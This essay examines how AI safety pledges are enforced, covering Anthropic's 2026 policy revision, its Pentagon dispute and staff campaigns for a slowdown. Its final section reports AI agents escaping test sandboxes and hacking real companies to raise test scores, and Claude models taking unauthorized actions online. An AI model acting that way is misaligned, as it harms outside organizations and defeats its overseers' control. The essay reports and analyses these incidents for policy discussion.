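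Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, said that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. He asked people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. One reader searched for a published prediction by Yudkowsky that the RSP was empty and found none, though Habryka remembered him making such predictions in front of about 30 people in 2024. People who shared Yudkowsky's view had never trusted the RSP, so Anthropic could not lose their trust by changing it.

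Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company had misjudged how the political environment would look by 2026, "which is sad", but that the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could verify more of what the company did. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He rejected the idea that the company could revise the RSP whenever it liked, since this revision had taken him a year of difficult work.

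The texts partly support both sides. Anthropic always reserved the right to amend the policy, and from 2024 the policy had an escape clause broad enough to cover much of what the company feared. But the first version led readers to expect mostly small changes, with a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, and Anthropic did not claim that such an emergency existed in February 2026. Version 3.0 also goes further than the old escape clause. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic could previously lower its safeguards when a careless competitor was at or near a threshold, and it is now prepared to cross the threshold first. Anthropic followed the amendment procedure but did not meet an expectation it had encouraged and benefited from.

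### What the pledge did while it lasted

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They compared three options. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the pledge openly and add other measures. They particularly valued the Risk Reports because these also cover some models that the company uses only internally, where a dangerous model can do harm before any release.

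They were partly dissatisfied because Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. They thought it could have made firmer promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain level of ability. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

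Williams and Freund argue that the pledge had an effect whether or not Anthropic ever paused. While it was in force, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted heavy public scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators. A journalist could have compared the release with the pledge's sentence in bold type. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway. Williams and Freund do not expect that to provoke the same reaction.

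In the inequality, the revision therefore meant that Anthropic accepted *V* once, in February 2026, and reduced the losses of talent, trust and regulatory standing that would follow if it later released an unsafe model. A company that revises a pledge before a particular model makes the change necessary can present it as a matter of principle. Karnofsky wrote that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal. Critics agreed that early notice was more honest, so Anthropic earned some goodwill by acting at what was probably also the least damaging time.

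### What the change cost

Mowshowitz found that nearly all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises, and he cites a Wall Street Journal headline, "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Futurism compared the company to OpenAI, whose turn towards commerce had prompted Anthropic's founders to leave. The change was almost certain to be noticed, partly because Anthropic announced it and gave TIME an exclusive interview. If informal enforcement failed, it did so after the change had been noticed and reported.

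It is unclear whether anyone resigned because of the change. Williams and Freund listed a loss of trust among the harms but no departures, and their list would not include employees who left quietly. Some staff agreed with the decision, and many had a financial reason to stay because they held shares that were rising quickly in value. Those who objected had fewer places to go than Jan Leike had in 2024, when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, which then had a pause pledge. OpenAI's framework already had an escape clause, so an Anthropic researcher who moved there would have met the same problem.

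Removing the pledge did not stop investors from putting more money into Anthropic at a much higher valuation. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post by an engineer, gives the timeline. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation on February 12, twelve days before it published the new policy, so that round does not show how investors reacted to the change. On May 28 it announced another $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, about two and a half times the earlier one and above OpenAI's valuation of about $852 billion. On June 1 it confirmed that it had confidentially filed a draft registration to sell shares to the public.

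The $585 billion rise in Anthropic's valuation after February is weak evidence that investors did not penalize the removal, because the rise could have hidden a large loss. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly, so, as with OpenAI in 2024, nobody can measure a fall in the days after the news. A drop of 5.8 percent, the size of Kraft Heinz's after it missed its climate target, would have been worth about $22 billion at the February valuation.

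Investors might equally have welcomed the change. A company that has promised to stop work under certain conditions carries a risk that its competitors do not, and removing the promise removes that risk. Dropping a pause pledge could therefore increase investors' trust in a developer. This would be a serious problem for informal enforcement, which depends on investors joining in the punishment.

The comparison is harder still because any of several other events could have outweighed a loss of trust. In the same month, the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic for refusing to lift limits on military uses of Claude, and Enterprise AI World put both stories in one headline. The refusal may have improved the company's standing with people who disliked its decision to drop the pledge, as it did with Mowshowitz. Anthropic's products were also improving. Mowshowitz considered Claude Opus 4.6 and the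 programming tool Claude Code clearly at the frontier, and in April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find thousands of security flaws in widely used software.

Some customers were disappointed, including the engineer who writes Tech Trenches. He had chosen Anthropic as a supplier and recommended it to others partly because of its pause pledge, and he felt foolish when the company removed the pledge. He does not say he has stopped using Claude. His reaction fits the expectation that a developer loses few customers when it breaks a safety pledge.

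Federal officials were unlikely to punish the change. They were more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, as Anthropic complained, and the Pentagon objected that the company had kept too many restrictions.

Williams and Freund feared that competitors would treat the change as permission to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Many of those frameworks copied Anthropic's, so competitors can justify doing so by citing its statement that the old commitments were unrealistic. If they do weaken them, it will be hard to tell how much Anthropic's example contributed, since OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its safeguards ten months before Anthropic's change.

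The clearest harm is that some people no longer believe Anthropic's promises, and this may matter more later than it did in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's new position depends on persuading others to act together. Its competitors would have to believe that it will match their safeguards, and governments would have to believe its warnings. In June 2026 the company published a report proposing a slowdown that it would join if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The engineer at Tech Trenches, who had believed the previous pledge, read this as one that Anthropic would never have to keep, because another developer would always refuse.

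## The Pentagon's penalty on Anthropic for keeping its usage limits

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic removed its pause pledge, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop two limits on how the American military could use Claude. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, which lets officials exclude a supplier from military systems as a danger to national security, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A federal appeals court has upheld part of the penalty. Anthropic lost official goodwill by keeping two of its safety pledges, whereas the argument for informal enforcement depends on companies losing goodwill when they break them.

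### Two limits and an ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human making the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

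The Pentagon accepted the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. That fall, during talks about a new deployment, it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two.

Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still do serious harm. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

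In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. At the February 24 meeting he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said many other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or its affiliates. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

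Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump announced his order, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon's formal letter, dated March 3, was narrower, covering only military procurement. It was still the first time an American company had been designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

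OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei called that agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic more easily because another leading developer was ready to supply the military.

### The government's security argument

The Pentagon's main argument was about who controls a tool that soldiers depend on. An unelected supplier that can forbid a lawful operation holds what Hegseth called "veto power" over military decisions. AI adds to the problem because no one can fully inspect a model and the supplier trains each new version. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The military would then be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

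Michael also objected to how Anthropic behaved. He said its leaders had offered exceptions to the limits only if the Pentagon called them in real time for permission. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked this to the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

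Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) made a milder version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that commanders can't be sure an essential tool will work if its vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

The government gave up much of its technical argument in court. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government stopped defending the claim about interference during an operation and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It kept a narrower concern, that Anthropic might build its own moral views into a future version in ways the tests would miss. Any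 developer could do that, but Anthropic was the one that had told the Pentagon it objected to certain uses.

The argument about control does not depend on these details. A military has good reason to avoid a supplier that can refuse it, but it can buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The argument is therefore a much better reason to end the contract than to forbid defense contractors to use Claude in unrelated civilian work.

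### Two courts and two explanations

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

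Timing was important to Lin's reasoning. The Pentagon had worked under the limits for two years, and she found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the press. Officials also did not act as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and on March 4, after he had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not make an example of a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

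The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

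On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerns what an "adversary" might do to a military system, but the 2018 law in this case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, so Anthropic could qualify as a risk because it shapes what each new version of Claude will do.

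Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a share of a $200 million contract. Officials had also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. They acted only when the company rejected a contract term they considered essential.

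Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism, though CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

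On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

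The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon penalized Anthropic. Katsas thought the Pentagon excluded the company for keeping its limits, and Lin thought officials punished it for defending them in public. If Lin is right, a company that quietly turned down the Pentagon's terms might have lost only the contract. Both explanations are discouraging for informal enforcement, but Lin's may be worse, because it would give companies a reason to keep quiet about their pledges, and outsiders can enforce only the pledges they know about.

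### What the penalty cost

The Pentagon agreement was small for a company that investors had just valued at $380 billion. Hegseth's wider ban was far more dangerous to Anthropic because it would have forced every company that works for the military to choose between that work and using Claude.

Some customers began to leave before any court had ruled. Many defense contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model even for non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and would reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.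 It made that estimate for a lawsuit in which large losses helped its case.

Lin's March order limited these effects within four weeks. The government later cited Anthropic's revenue growth from April to June as evidence that the label had not hurt the company's reputation. Lin gave this little weight because her order was already protecting the company. What remained of the penalty evidently did not alarm investors, who valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, while the D.C. Circuit was still letting the second designation stand.

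Anthropic could have lost much more if the California court had not protected it from the consequences of keeping its safety pledge, which no court would have forced it to keep.

Anthropic still treats the dispute as a threat to its business and warns about it in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might put off buying Claude, decide against it or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast, but it does tell investors that a safety position can cost them money even if the company wins in court.

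### Help from competitors' employees

On March 13, a group of employees at Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies also filed a brief, arguing that the government's actions would discourage debate among the people who best understand how AI could cause a catastrophe.

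This support is striking because OpenAI's employees were defending a competitor against the Pentagon, which their own company had just agreed to supply. But they were asking judges to act, and a legal brief does not pressure an employer the way a threat to resign does. The 38 signers in California were also far fewer than the 747 who had demanded Altman's return in 2023.

The case may even have weakened the bargaining position of staff who want similar limits at their own companies. When Google's employees demanded an end to Project Maven in 2018, the company stood to lose one contract. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that already supplies the Pentagon and insists on such limits must also consider that it might be designated a security risk.

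Retired military officers, 149 former judges and several trade associations also supported Anthropic. The associations had a direct interest, since their members had built Claude into products they sold to the government. They reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that the government could treat their members as it had treated Anthropic. As with OpenAI's exit agreements, people objected more readily when they had something to lose.

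### A regulatory cost with the opposite sign

In February 2026, Anthropic would have avoided a severe penalty by giving up its two limits. The regulatory cost of breaking its pledge to keep them, *R* in the inequality *p* × (*T* + *U* + *R*) ≥ *G*, was therefore negative.

A hostile government can cancel out pressure from everyone else, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that dropping the limits would have cost Anthropic $3 billion because staff and customers were angry, but would have saved a contract worth $0.2 billion. Everyone would have known, so *p* is 1. If the government had taken no position, the company would have kept the limits, since 3 is more than 0.2. Now suppose officials threaten the company with $4 billion of losses unless it drops the limits. *R* is then −4, the left-hand side falls to −1, and a company that weighs only these things drops them.

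Anthropic did not give in. It may have expected an even stronger reaction from its staff and customers if it did, or hoped that the courts would block the penalty. Its leaders may also have cared about the limits themselves, a motive the inequality leaves out. The company told the Pentagon that dropping them would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. Its refusal is the strongest evidence so far that a developer will sometimes keep a safety commitment at great risk to its business.

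The sign of *R* depends on who governs and what they want at the time. In 2023 the White House collected voluntary safety pledges from AI developers. In July 2025 Trump's Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic while the two limits were in force, and less than eight months later it punished the company for refusing to remove them. A developer that publishes a pledge meant to last for years cannot know whether future officials will reward or object to it.

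Different parts of a government do not always act together. In April 2026 White House officials held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with Amodei about Mythos, its model for finding security flaws. NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it. Anthropic had kept its usage limits throughout, so the limits did not rule out good relations with officials. But those officials would presumably have wanted Mythos regardless of what Anthropic had pledged.

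### Limits on use and pause pledges

A limit on use burdens a developer much less than a pause does. Anthropic's two limits restricted what certain customers could do with a finished product, and the company could still train new models and sell them to everyone else. This difference helps explain why Anthropic defended its limits in the same week it removed its pause pledge.

Officials might also react differently to a pause. The Pentagon might not object to a short one, because it could keep using the models it already had. A long pause would leave it with outdated models, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government might try to compel a developer to keep supplying the models it wants. The September ruling does not settle whether the 2018 law could apply to a company that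 declines to build a new model, because it concerned restrictions on a product the Pentagon was already using.

It was also obvious whether Anthropic had kept its limits, because Hegseth demanded a specific contract term by a specific hour. But a developer usually judges for itself whether a pause is due, so it could avoid a conflict with a government that opposed a pause by deciding that none was due. The government might then never need to threaten anyone in public.

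## The staff campaign for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including several of their leaders, asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI progress. In September a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew more than 100 million views. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training that summer, and by November both had agreed to let outside evaluators in. AI staff had not acted together on this scale since the OpenAI revolt of 2023, and this time they were campaigning about safety. But the employees did not ask any company to keep a safety pledge. The dates also suggest that the companies paused training mainly because their models had broken into other organizations' computers.

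### From single resignations to a joint letter

The first departures of 2026 resembled those of 2024, when OpenAI's safety researchers left one at a time. By February 13, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, had resigned publicly, according to Future Humanism (2026). Sharma wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in Intelligibberish, *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us*, 2026). Hitzig wrote in the New York Times that she objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising. Sharma's complaint was general and Hitzig's was about a business model, so neither put much pressure on a particular safety pledge. Sharma also left at least 11 days before Anthropic announced the end of its pause pledge, though he may have known the change was coming.

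On July 28, AI staff published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by August 2. The signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller developers such as Thinking Machines. The many senior signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of AI safety at Google. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 over its treatment of safety, signed as an Anthropic employee.

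The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said society might need "the option to buy time". Their one request was for Washington to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. Some headlines instead described the request as a call for a slowdown.

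The letter's signers asked nothing of their employers. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, the reason Anthropic gave in February for removing its pause pledge. Kaplan could therefore defend the removal that month and sign the letter in July without contradicting himself. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

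Belfield described staff who raise the penalty for a decision by threatening to withhold their work. The letter's signers were instead trying to reduce *G*, the gain from breaking a pledge. If governments could make all the leading developers slow down together, a company would gain less by racing ahead, and a smaller penalty would be enough to make it keep its word. This could work better than asking one company to make a sacrifice that its rivals would exploit. But it depends on governments acting, and until they do, a company that breaks a pledge faces no larger penalty than before.

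OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. OpenAI agreed that the industry might have to pace development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment. The employers could easily endorse the request because it committed them to nothing and because the signers, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, did not threaten to leave. The signers were also a minority, since all 1,324 together would have equaled less than a third of OpenAI's workforce alone.

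The letter may still have made later pressure easier to organize. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Employees who might keep quiet if they were worrying alone can raise the subject at work with less risk when they know that a thousand colleagues have signed the same statement. The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 had no such public list. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved, which is more than the letter requested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called the letter the most important in years, largely because so many people inside the companies were willing to sign it.

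### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on September 8 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but raced anyway because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

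Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up money made his warning more credible. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He expected that it eventually would, because he thought companies that have to race will "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models.

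His posts had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation in 2024, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Two senior colleagues agreed with much of what he had written but stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had earlier defended its pause conditions as "very clear". He now wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

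Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, made a similar statement in a personal capacity. He wrote that concern tended to rise with seniority among employees, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, researchers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior" and had no reliable way to align them.

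A company can dismiss a resignation by suggesting that the person was new, unhappy or poorly informed, but Anthropic could hardly say that about Hubinger, who heads its alignment research. Hubinger also still sees the company's latest results, whereas Coxon's inside knowledge became less useful as soon as he left. Hubinger can still put pressure on the company by threatening to resign, which Coxon can no longer do. If Anthropic later trained a superintelligent model without a plan for aligning it, journalists and lawmakers could quote its own research leader against it.

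But by staying, senior staff also show their employer that believing in a serious risk of human extinction is not enough to make them leave. Stanciuc presents Hubinger as accepting the argument that Coxon finally rejected, that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worried least. Neither Hubinger nor Marks said publicly what Anthropic would have to do to make them resign. Without such a condition, their agreement with Coxon added little to the talent cost *T* of any particular decision. It also did not set them against their chief executive, Amodei, who replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published what paddo characterized as a plan to keep building.

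David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the fall after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the rigor of a nuclear plant. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as the models became more capable. Both quotations appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

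Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. He was well placed to know, since his reports were among the main evidence outsiders had about the company's tests. If he is right, a developer can follow every clause of its safety framework and still be careless, and outsiders who check its conduct against the framework will find nothing to punish.

Two days before his essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and the newspaper reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) found no statement from the researchers in the coverage, and OpenAI had not said what the information was. It might have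 had nothing to do with a safety pledge. Still, the case shows that serving staff can lose their jobs for giving confidential evidence to outsiders, even though Hubinger and Marks published opinions without apparent penalty.

### Why the companies paused training

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their models attacked real computer systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

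Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on July 30. A misconfigured test environment run by another company had given Claude models internet access, and they entered real systems without authorization. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online in a separate test, where the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. In all these cases the testers had switched off Claude's usual cybersecurity safeguards to see what it could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

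After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, so a badly designed reward can teach it to cheat. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of what its models did. Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause. Axios' account suggests he said this before his podcast interview on July 28, the day the staff letter appeared, in which case the letter cannot have caused the pause.

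Staff concern might have had more influence on what followed. Nolan reported in September that both companies had paused training partly because their employees were increasingly alarmed. That is more plausible for Anthropic, which described its pause on August 31, a month after the letter. But Anthropic attributed its changes to the incidents, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also gave them as the reason for halting reinforcement learning. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

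The two influences are hard to separate completely because some signatories of the letter also direct the research, including OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Their worries may have made OpenAI's response to the incident more cautious without anyone threatening anything. However, the campaign had no comparable effect in the months before July, when the February resignations were already public but no one had yet reported a model hacking another company.

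### What the "Critical" rating changed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may also have slowed the company's work. A model reaches the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this threshold.

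In response to this provisional finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, such as running code. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

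OpenAI reported on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that a significant number of other jobs involving Astra were still paused. The new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down.

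OpenAI did not pause again after the final rating. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level, and said its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. By September 9 it had released the model, although it planned to limit access to the most advanced cybersecurity features.

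OpenAI could do this without breaching its framework, which requires it to slow a Critical model only until it judges that suitable safeguards are in place. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the harmful requests in jailbreak tests, leaving the rest for other safeguards to catch, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and it alone decided that the results were sufficient.

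The framework's clearest effect was therefore to delay work in August, though the incident had already given OpenAI reason to tighten its security. OpenAI attributes the earlier two-week stop to the incident. Still, the Astra case is a better result for safety frameworks than the earlier cases. OpenAI publicly declared, before it was certain, that its model might have crossed a dangerous threshold, and it accepted delays and higher computing costs.

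OpenAI may have been willing to make that finding partly because the consequences were tolerable. At Anthropic, Karnofsky had felt pressure not to make such a finding when it might have required a pause of years. Astra's rating delayed OpenAI by some weeks, and it also showed potential customers that the model was exceptionally good at cybersecurity. A Critical rating for automated AI research could set the company back much further, because it would have to hold back the model that might speed up all its later work.

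On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to *Path to Astra*. Nolan reported that OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on the same date. These were probably the same run. If so, OpenAI ended the pause on its most ambitious project once it thought it had made the work safe, rather than violating the pause. Smaller experiments remained on hold. The restart came one month after OpenAI's chief scientist had signed a letter warning that development could outrun human control.

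OpenAI also plans to revise the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to the breach and to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. OpenAI said the new version would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. That aim is sensible because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not yet a public product. The revision could also relax the rules that made Astra expensive, and critics will have to compare the two versions to see whether it does.

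On December 1 the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was slowing down again, delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure that it met safety standards (republished by SecurityWeek as *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Since removing its pause pledge in February, Anthropic has paused some training and delayed a new model without a binding pledge to do either. This weakens the case that companies pause because of pause pledges. Six weeks is also much shorter than the halt Karnofsky had feared under the old pledge.

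### Evaluators inside the companies

In the fall, both companies agreed to admit embedded evaluators, the most concrete concession to outside scrutiny. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

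OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

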